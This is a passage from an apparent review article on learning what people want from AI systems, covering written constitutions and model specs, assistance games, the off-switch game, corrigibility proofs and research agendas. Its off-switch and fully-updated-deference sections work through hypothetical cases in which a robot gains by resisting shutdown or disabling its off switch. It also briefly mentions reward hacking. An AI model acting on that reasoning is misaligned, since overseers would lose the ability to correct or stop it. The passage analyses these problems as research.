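Response times thus helped most with unfamiliar people. However, the proof that they solve the problem assumes that many people with identical rewards answer each question, so that random variation in their times averages out. A single new user provides only one time per question.

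### Instructions in words

A written instruction can settle many cases, while a comparison covers only one pair of replies. Suppose an assistant handles 50 kinds of request and must learn, for each kind, whether people want to hear about factual errors. If the 50 answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, learning them all takes at least 50 comparisons, whereas the instruction "Always point out factual errors" settles all of them.

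A written rule about factual errors can guide an assistant only because the assistant already knows what a factual error is. Suppose that 10 of 50 kinds of request involve fiction or advertising. If the assistant finds it equally likely that the rule does or does not apply to each of those 10, then 10 bits of uncertainty remain. The text alone does not determine the rule's meaning, which also depends on the language and the extensive background knowledge that the writer and reader share.

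Developers now rely heavily on such texts. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the document favours broad values and good judgment over rigid rules, and gives reasons for every value and rule. Under one passage, reprinted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude should prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles if the two conflict. Most of Claude's tasks involve no such conflict, according to the constitution, so ordinary comparisons would reveal little about this priority.

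### When readers disagree about a rule

In constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges which of two replies better follows a written principle, and its judgements become training data. If the principle is ambiguous, the training data depends on how the model interprets it.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this ambiguity by asking five open models whether replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including one that requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. The measure is sensitive, since five independent judges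 who each give the usual verdict 87% of the time would also fail to be unanimous in half of cases.

Courts handle ambiguity with rules of interpretation, such as reading a law narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. When He and colleagues instructed all five models to follow the same rule of interpretation, the models usually agreed with each other more. They tested 12 such instructions on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations.

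They also had a language model rewrite ambiguous rules. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version required only that replies not "promote or condone" them. On a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is an even split, average disagreement between 12 ways of reading the rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But a cake recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, while it is unclear whether it satisfies the old one. The new rule also no longer requires the assistant to speak out against torture when the subject comes up. The researchers acknowledge that more consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended.

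Human readers also disagree about how to apply a written policy. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), the policy did not specify how to label a reply that changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request. Some annotators marked such replies as unsafe, but the reference label for them was "safe".

### When rules conflict

Written rules can be ambiguous, which leaves several rewards possible, or they can conflict, which may leave no acceptable reply. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for both problems by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve leading models answered, and another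 model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. All five broke the rules in 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most with one another, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. The three AI judges who assessed the answers also often disagreed. One flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, and the others flagged about 36%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, and another rejected it for what it left out.

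Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a flaw in the rules, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and they may all resolve a real contradiction in the same way. Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text itself. They split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had Claude Opus 5 look for contradictions. For each contradiction, the model had to describe a concrete situation, show that no reply could satisfy both rules, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

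When the model had to supply proof, it reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. Without that requirement, the same model reported 221, of which only three were real. In one confirmed case, a developer's program requests only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

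The search found only five contradictions in 405 rules, although it may have missed some. Most of the 70,000 divergent cases that Zhang and colleagues found probably occur because the rules permit several answers and the models give different ones, rather than because the rules contradict each other.

Developers can use such disagreements to improve a text. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which models from different companies apply a constitution to real conversations. When they disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a correction for a person to review. The models have to come from different companies because related models share biases, so they can agree even when the text is unclear.

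### What pretraining contributes

Short instructions work as well as they do because language models have already learned from human writing what people usually mean. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers replaced a detailed constitution with roughly one principle, to do what is "good for humanity". The resulting model detected harmful content better than one trained with RLHF, but more specific principles gave developers better control over particular behaviours.

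Pretraining gives the learner a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible rewards before it receives any feedback. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely rewards takes 10 bits. If pretraining already gives the true reward a probability of one in four, about 2 bits are enough. If it gives the true reward one chance in a million, the learner needs about 20 bits, more than the 10 it would have needed with no prior knowledge. If it rules out the true reward, no amount of feedback will lead the learner to it.

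Unlike a simplicity prior, a prior based on human writing can favour the explanation that the smoker wants to be healthy and sometimes fails, because people often write about such smokers. But when feedback cannot distinguish two rewards, the choice between them depends only on the prior, which is not guaranteed to favour the correct one.

The result also depends on which model the developers start from, as it did for the reward models built on Gemma and Llama. He and colleagues found that all five of their models tended to read rules broadly, but to different degrees and not for every rule, so the same constitution could produce different behaviour in different models. Knowing what people usually mean also gives a model little information about what an unusual person means, or about situations nobody has written about. A model that understands an instruction perfectly may still not follow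 it, because understanding comes from predicting text, while behaviour also depends on what later training rewards.

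## When should a system ask or defer instead of acting?

So far, developers have collected the feedback and written the instructions before a system starts work. A deployed assistant can also learn during a task. It can act on its best guess, ask a question, or propose an action and let a person stop it. The best choice depends on how much the assistant still has to learn and how reliable the person's answer would be.

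### Helping with a goal that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call such models assistance games. At each step, both players see the state of the world s and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

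Here θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over it. The robot aims to maximise the human's reward, so if it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

The human has a reason to teach the robot because they share the same reward. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52 and she works as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips. A robot that began with all values of θ equally likely can then infer only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00 instead of 1.04, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, which raises the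 total to 51.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators do the task as well as they can, but here that would be the worse way to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the best demonstration also depends on what the robot already believes. If the robot already knew θ, the human would have no reason to make a staple.

Earlier researchers solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in a version of Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The reward goes up by 1 for each correct change to a block and down by 1 for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The new method trains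 a network to predict both the plan and the player's next moves, then uses those predictions to search for good actions.

A simulated player completed 71% of the house with 200 block changes when working alone, and 80% with 158 when working with the assistant. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant could work out which others were wrong and remove those too.

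The shared reward also matters for safety. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant gains by stopping the player from placing blocks that it could place.

The method needs a good model of the player. Models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real players badly, and the best ones combined planning with imitation of recorded games. Training also requires a known goal for each simulated game, which is easy to supply when the goal is a house plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. This should encourage clarifying questions and give the assistant less reason to deceive the user. But the assistant would be optimising the judge's reading of the task, so anything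 that reading leaves out would matter, as it does with a reward model.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Developers who write a reward by hand have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

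Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote, w̃, as evidence about the reward she meant, w:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V(w̃, w))

V is the average reward, measured by w, of the behaviour that the written reward w̃ produces in the environment the designer wrote it for, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. That environment had no lava, so V is the same whether or not w penalises lava. The robot should therefore remain unsure about lava, even though w̃ gives lava a definite value.

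Uncertainty about the reward for lava is not enough to keep the robot out of it. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 and −10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will still take the short cut. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore add cautious planning, and their simulated robot then avoids the lava. The robot could also ask Alice. Either approach works only if the robot knows which environment she had in mind and its set of possible rewards includes one that penalises lava.

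### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a robot in an assistance game would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

| What the robot does | Average reward |
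|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Defers to a judge who errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−2) = 0.46 |

If the judge errs with probability e, deferring yields 0.6 − 1.4e on average, so it is better than switching off when e is below about 43%.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. Deferring helps in the same way as asking a useful question, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. The robot would have no reason to keep an off switch that triggered at random, because it would learn nothing about the action from it.

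The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Suppose the person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, comparing the action's value with the 0 from switching off. She wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, because the bad action has more at stake. Deferring to her yields 0.34, slightly more than deferring to a judge who makes as many mistakes overall but errs at the same rate on both actions. In the extreme case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because only the car can determine what it should do.

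*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Developers could make a robot defer more often by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but it would then also ask when it should act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

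Private information can also remove the reason to defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and others that it can lead even aligned systems to resist shutdown. Suppose the robot has seen test results, hidden from the person, that show the action is worth +1. She knows only the original odds, so she expects −0.2 and would stop the action. Deferring therefore earns 0, while acting earns 1. She could take the robot's request as a sign that the tests went well, but if she approves every request for that reason, the off switch no longer protects her from the robot's mistakes.

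### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Let p be the probability that the action is good. Acting earns 3p − 2 on average, and deferring to the judge who errs 10% of the time earns 1.1p − 0.2. Once p is above about 95%, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, when the person is imperfect, a robot must be somewhat uncertain to have a reason to keep its off switch.

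Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. They add that a robot that expects to learn more later has a reason to resist shutdown now. In the example, it could disable the switch, learn what the person wants some other way, and then decide. If it would be wrong only 5% of the time, this plan has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.07 = 0.53, compared with 0.46 for deferring. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the person's decision is the only source of information in their model.

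If the robot learns the right reward, losing its reason to defer may do little harm. The danger is greatest when its set of possible rewards omits the true one. Suppose an assistant assumes that a job applicant wants either a formal letter or an informal one, and that she objects to the wrong kind 90% of the time and the right kind 10% of the time. In fact, she no longer wants to apply, and she objects to twelve formal drafts and ten informal ones. Each objection to a formal draft multiplies the odds that she wants an informal letter by nine, and each objection to an informal draft divides them by nine. After 22 objections, the assistant puts the odds at 81 to 1 that she wants an informal letter, so it has little reason to ask again.

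A wrong model of human error can have the same effect. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it might conclude that she has a bias against admitting what she really likes.

### Can the system's uncertainty be made to last?

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to the objection in an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that a system can become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers gave every better one a probability of zero, which a broad prior would avoid. He added that if the prior omitted the true reward but included one that would give people 99.9% of the achievable benefit when pursued, people would still be far better off than without help. He also noted that "keep observing" is an action that a person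 may want to stop, so the system should ask before doing that too, unless observing is certain to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that a system stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He also expects any value-learning rule that people can currently write down to end up far from what they really value. Even a perfect rule would not make the system correctable, because the system would have no reason to let anyone change the rule.

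The article concludes that the main question seems to be whether a system could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. Russell's broad prior would help the job applicant, but it is not enough when feedback cannot distinguish between the remaining rewards. The system then gains nothing by asking, so if it maximises average reward, it acts despite its uncertainty. A rule based on worst-case regret could still make it cautious. Russell's 99.9% condition would also be sufficient, but developers would have to know how the system behaves when it strongly optimises the learned reward, which is hard to test in advance.

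A system can detect some failures from the data. If the applicant wanted an informal letter, the chance that she would object to all ten informal drafts would be one in ten billion under the assistant's assumptions. A system could check whether any reward in its set explains the feedback, and stop and ask if none does. This check would not detect a wrong reward that fits the feedback well.

Another option is to reward deference directly in training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, instead of relying on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses this proposal, which comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It is an open question whether a system trained this way would still defer in unfamiliar situations.

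### Giving deference priority over the task

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. In 2015, Nate Soares and others proposed a stricter definition. The system must shut down when asked, neither prevent its off switch from being pressed nor cause it to be pressed, and ensure that any systems it creates are corrigible too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal task. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) proved that an added safety layer could make a system accept changes to its goals, provided nothing in its environment was powerful enough to break the layer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates. It also notes that the off-switch result applies only to systems already trying to serve a person's interests.

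*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five goals and weights the safety goals heavily enough that they take priority over the task. The weights below are one set that meets the paper's conditions if task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1.

| Goal | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 34 |
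| Keeping the off switch available | 0 if access is unchanged, down to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if other options stay open, down to −1 | 21 |
| Task reward | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Waiting for approval always scores higher than acting without it. An assistant that waits but lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at the task scores 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, while one that acts without approval but is truthful, harmless and completely successful scores −34 + 22 + 1 = −11.

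Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, then does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds however certain the system is about what people want and however often people make mistakes, so fully updated deference is no longer a problem. The proof is fairly simple because the first goal directly rewards waiting. But constant waiting can be impractical. If an assistant takes 10,000 steps a day and each approval takes ten seconds, reviewing them all would take about 28 hours a day.

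### Is a short list of goals easier to learn?

Nayebi presents the short list as a way to avoid encoding all human values, since the lower bound on communication grows with the number of objectives. People who disagree about ethics might also agree that a system should wait for approval and tell the truth.

However, a goal as broad as truthfulness can require a lot of learning, and measuring impact requires deciding which changes to the world matter. Task reward is also one of the goals, so developers still have to learn what people want from each task, although mistakes there should no longer override the safety goals. Nayebi acknowledges that current measures of honesty and impact work for short chats, and that applying them to agents that work for hours will require much better data.

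Nayebi also gives a guarantee for imperfectly learned goals. With the weights above, if the learned total score is never off by more than 0.001 and the policy scores within 0.001 of the best possible, the chance of violating a safety goal in one round is at most about 5.5%. The paper's abstract calls this error a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error across all possible histories. As with reward models, developers cannot establish such a limit by testing a sample.

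### How far the guarantees extend

The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It holds only if the loss from violating a safety goal now outweighs anything the system could gain later, so the discount factor γ must be small. Nayebi's calculation allows at most 1/3. The actual limit is below 1/9, because low impact has the smallest weight of the four safety goals, while the possible later gain depends on the sum of all the weights. Nayebi suggests capping rewards if γ is larger, but this does not help, because capping every step's reward also caps the immediate loss.

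A small γ also weakens the bound on the chance of failure, which contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, this sum is about 1.1 billion, so the learning and planning errors would have to be extraordinarily small for the bound to be useful.

Nayebi also argues that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility, but the five weighted goals add up to a single reward. In the impossibility proof, the system can replace its reward with a number higher than anything it could otherwise earn. A system maximising the weighted sum would do the same, so the positive results depend on ruling out that action.

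Adversaries could also change a system's goals after deployment. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified system will ever violate corrigibility, and proposes checking a limited number of steps instead. But a system counts as safe under this check if its estimated violation rate is below 25%. With enough samples, a system that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass.

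Even a perfectly corrigible system can do harm. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything, so the system waits, tells the truth, receives permission and earns −2. To guarantee a benefit in a single round, Nayebi assumes that shutting down is harmless on average and that the overseer stops every action that looks worse than shutting down, given what she knows. For multiple steps, the formula guarantees a benefit only if there are no errors and every round is expected to earn the maximum task reward.

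## What should researchers work on if the true reward cannot be identified?

Suppose a travel assistant can learn from two of a traveller's past bookings. She once paid €30 extra for a flight that saved her three hours. Another time, she took the train when a flight would have saved three hours for €90 extra. If she considered both options each time, she values an hour at between €10 and €30. On her next trip, the flight saves three hours and costs €120 more than the train. She would want it only if she valued an hour at more than €40, so the assistant should book the train.

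Whether the assistant has learned enough depends on the goal. Identification research aims to find the right reward, which here means the exact value of an hour, and the assistant has not found it. But it has already made a decision that is acceptable under every reward still possible, which is the aim of robustness research.

| | Identification research | Robustness research |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The inferred reward matches the true one, apart from harmless differences | The chosen action has low regret under every reward that fits |
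| Typical work | Models of human error, richer kinds of feedback, proofs of identifiability | Cautious policies, measures of ambiguity and coverage, rules for when to ask |
| When another question is worth asking | When the answer would rule out some rewards | When the answer could lower the worst-case regret |
| How it fails | A wrong model of people leads to the wrong reward | The set of rewards omits the true one, or is so wide that no useful action looks safe |

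### Designing around the gap

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) made an early case for robustness research by comparing rewards to contracts. Contracts rarely cover every situation, because the people writing them lack information and drafting costs money. The paper argues that designers usually cannot write a perfect reward either, and should plan for a permanent gap between what a system pursues and what people want.

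Parties to a contract handle such gaps in ways that an AI system could copy. They may agree to renegotiate when they know more, as an assistant can ask later. They may also leave a court to fill the gap, as an assistant can apply standards that somebody else maintains. Designers then have to choose between working on a more complete reward now and postponing some decisions until they have more information.

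Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. The tractable problems include careless annotators, unrepresentative groups of evaluators, and evaluators who see only part of what happened. The fundamental ones include tasks that are too hard for people to judge, evaluators whom a system can mislead, reward models that generalise badly from correct labels, and the difficulty of fitting one reward to a diverse society.

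Casper and colleagues call a problem "fundamental" if solving it completely would require a method other than RLHF. This is a weaker claim than saying that no evidence could solve it. They admit that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is blurred. For example, they classify partial observation as tractable because developers can show evaluators more. But Lang and colleagues later proved that if developers don't, even unlimited comparisons may leave the reward ambiguous.

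For the fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues recommend several layers of safety measures that fail in different cases. If two checks each miss 10% of failures, together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same failures.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* recommends that developers treat people's capacity to judge as a limited resource, measure it, and use it where it matters most. The paper's lower bound doesn't apply to developers who ask many questions about the same values, but the advice is still sound for them. It also applies to both kinds of research.

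### A claimed proof of impossibility

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a much stronger claim, that no specification can ever fully capture harm. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. Young's theorem states that

I(O; I) < H(O)

The specification always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. In the proof sketch, harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine harm completely, which contradicts this.

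The first step assumes the conclusion. A description can exactly match something external to it. Suppose the only possible harm in a kitchen is serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and a rule forbids exactly that. If half of the possible orders would break the rule, the entropy H(O) and the mutual information I(O; I) are both 1 bit, even though the customers and their allergies are external to the rule. Harm in the wider world is far more complex, but that difficulty comes from the nature of harm, not from its being external.

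Young also proposes measuring both quantities to test whether I(O; I) ≤ H(O). This inequality holds for any two variables, so no measurement could refute it. In Young's example, people's labels for medical triage cases have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and a system captures 0.4 bits of that. This would show that the system is imperfect, but not that every system must be.

A more serious flaw in the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), which Young suggests as a measure of safety, is that it gives a perfect score of 1 to a specification that labels every harmful act safe and every safe act harmful. Reversed labels carry as much information as correct ones. Young would also estimate H(O) from how much people disagree, but if everyone agrees on which 500 of 1,000 cases are harmful, their disagreement is zero while H(O) is 1 bit.

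Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference, but the practical recommendations do not depend on the proof. Young wants systems that operate safely when their specifications are incomplete, and suggests finding out which kinds of harm are less ambiguous. For instance, physical injury may be easier to specify than psychological harm. Developers could use such a ranking to decide where a written rule is enough and where human review is needed.

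### Why the reward still matters

The travel assistant's decision relied on the assumption that the traveller had considered both options. Suppose she never noticed the €90 flight, and an hour is worth €50 to her. The flight on her next trip is then worth 3 × 50 − 120 = €30 more to her than the train, so the real regret is €30, although the assistant calculated a worst-case regret of zero.

A better robust algorithm would make the same mistake because it would start from the same range of €10 to €30. To get the range right, the assistant needs a better model of how she chooses, which identification research tries to provide.

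The assistant could also widen the range. If it assumes only that an hour is worth between €10 and €60, the worst-case regret is €60 for the train and €90 for the flight. It should still book the train. The guarantee is now true but much weaker, and the assistant can strengthen it only by learning more about the traveller.

A reward is also useful for more than one decision. Lazzati and Metelli repeat the common description of a reward as a succinct representation of someone's preferences that transfers to other tasks. Knowing the exact value of an hour would help the assistant choose ferries, taxis and hotels near the station. If finding that value takes 100 questions, and settling each new kind of decision separately takes five, finding the value takes fewer questions overall once there are more than 20 kinds of decision.

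Lazzati and Metelli think that developers almost always know in advance what they will use a learned reward for. That seems right for a robot that stacks boxes but much less so for a general assistant whose users keep bringing it new tasks. And as the example of the two job applicants showed, a reward that fits the old feedback can fail in a new setting.

A proof that the true reward cannot be identified can still be valuable, because it shows which questions are missing. For example, comparisons of equal-length fragments cannot show whether a robot should leave a maze. Developers who know this can ask about fragments of different lengths instead.

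### Critics who would change the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to reward functions applies to both kinds of research. They would still use reward learning for narrow tasks such as travel planning, buying groceries and maths homework.

One of their reasons for not using it more widely is that annotators typically judge how well a reply follows instructions, not whether the reply is good for the user overall. A reward model fitted to these judgments can guide behaviour on similar tasks, but it contains little information about how to trade one part of a person's life against another.

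The role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer might be easier to learn. A good travel agent, for example, mentions cheaper options and does not book without permission. Developers could learn such a standard once and apply it to every client, and people who disagree about trips might agree on it. But a system still has to work out what the standard requires in each new case, and in the experiments on written constitutions, models often gave conflicting answers about this. Role-based standards may therefore reduce the problem of limited information, but they do not remove it.

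*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on value alignment, suggests that the field rarely discusses the values it wants AI to be aligned with. Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% do not specify whose values they mean. The reviewers searched for work citing four well-known papers on training with human preferences, so the focus on preferences is unsurprising. Of the papers that used human raters, 77% did not state how many there were, but this figure is rough because the reviewers' agreement on this question was only slightly better than chance.

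### What to report with a reward model

Casper and colleagues list details that developers should disclose to the public or to auditors. These include how the developers chose and trained the evaluators, how they selected the examples, what form the feedback took, and how consistent it was. The list also includes whether the reward model treats disagreement as noise, and what happened when testers tried to make the reward model and the policy fail.

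Anyone who wants to use a reward model for a particular purpose also needs to know how badly it could fail at that purpose. Developers could report Lazzati and Metelli's "uninformativeness", the smallest worst-case loss that the feedback allows.

Developers should state the assumption behind each such number, because the number alone can be misleading. For the travel assistant, they might report that booking the train has a worst-case regret of zero if the traveller considered every option, and €60 if she may have overlooked some and values an hour at no more than €60.

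The known guarantees for calculating such numbers require far too much data to be practical for language models, so developers will need rougher measures. They could report how often reward models built on different base models choose different replies, and how far the policy had moved from the starting model when people last checked its replies. If the developers then trained the policy further, users would know that the check no longer covered it.

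### How to divide an annotation budget

Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, and channel capacity gives a rough estimate of it. Suppose a careful review is right 90% of the time and costs five times as much as a quick one. The careful review provides 0.53 bits, or about 0.11 bits for the price of one quick review.

| Accuracy of a quick review | Bits from one quick review | Better value |
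|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | Careful review |
| 75% | 0.19 | Quick review |

Developers therefore need to measure accuracy before they decide, for example with a few questions whose answers they already know. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If all quick reviewers overlook the same hidden flaw, more quick reviews do not help, and developers should pay for careful ones where such flaws are likely.

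AI judges are even cheaper. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Current models are far more capable, but disagreement varied between tasks, which is a reason to have people check a sample of the AI's judgements on each new task.

Developers also need to reserve some human judgements for after training, because the actions that matter most are the trained policy's, which do not exist until then. If people judge 3,000 of these actions and find no serious failures, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With only 300 judgements, the limit is 1%. A developer who can collect 10,000 judgements and needs the 0.1% limit can therefore use at most 7,000 for training.

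### Which tests to run before deployment

Finding no failures in 3,000 judgements is reassuring only if the actions resemble those in real use and the judges would notice a failure. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If the judges notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, so a system that takes a million actions a day could fail up to 2,000 times a day.

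Developers can also look for signs that the policy is exploiting the reward model. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests training two reward models on separate sets of features. If the two models suddenly start pushing the policy in different directions, the policy might be reward hacking. The agenda poses this as an open question, and the method would fail if both models had the same error.

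Researchers should test whether a system that can ask for help asks at the right times. Suppose an assistant asks 100 questions, and 20 of the answers improve its decisions. In another 10 cases, it makes a mistake that a question would have prevented. Then 20% of its questions were useful, and it asked in 20 of the 30 cases where it needed to, or 67%. Developers should report both figures, because an assistant could score 100% on the second by asking about everything.

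### When to narrow a system's scope

If the worst-case regret is still high, developers can let the system do less. The travel assistant might choose between trains and flights on its own, because a mistake costs at most €60. It could ask before rebooking a missed connection, where a mistake might cost €400, and let a person book any trip for urgent medical treatment.

Some tasks may be too complex to specify, which *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives as another reason for narrow systems. The paper mentions a conjecture that many tasks have no formal specification shorter than a million lines of code. It cites the EU's AI Act as an illustration, which takes up 144 pages and is still far from formal. Nobody has proved the conjecture for ordinary tasks, but narrowing a task reduces the number of situations a specification has to cover.

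Narrowing the set of tasks a system handles can also leave people worse off, since they may give the excluded tasks to a less careful system or get no help with them. Regret counts these missed benefits as losses.

### What funders are asking for

Recent research agendas include both kinds of work. *Learning Theory* describes a setting where people care about hidden facts, such as whether anyone is suffering, and a system receives only observations and occasional feedback. It asks when the data would identify the true reward R\*, and how much data that would take. If the data cannot identify it, the agenda asks whether a system could at least find a lower and an upper limit,

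R_low ≤ R\* ≤ R_high

that are close enough together to rule out catastrophic actions. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, changing the traveller's seat is worth between −€5 and €10 to her. Cancelling her visa appointment to catch an earlier flight is worth between −€5,000 and €100. If a loss of more than €1,000 counts as catastrophic, the assistant can rule out the cancellation without knowing her exact reward. It does need to know how the actions compare with doing nothing, and not only with each other.

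UK AISI also asks whether a system can decline to act in unsafe cases and still guarantee that people lose little overall. The guarantee matters because a system that always declines is safe but useless.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, includes questions about how far better written specifications can reduce misalignment and how models should act when values are uncertain. It puts at least as much emphasis on measurement, including whether tests predict behaviour in real use and how to estimate the probability of rare failures that may never appear in a test.

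The Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with partners, has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, in fields from mathematics to economics. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for grants of up to $5 million, with a deadline in May 2026. Thinking Machines offers grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models with downloadable weights (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

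These totals cover much more than reward learning, so they do not show which kind of research receives more money. The agendas do suggest that funders want theory combined with other evidence. UK AISI's alignment team, for example, expects theoretical guarantees to form one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Other parts would come from testing the model's behaviour and studying its internal workings.

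### Problems that neither kind of research solves

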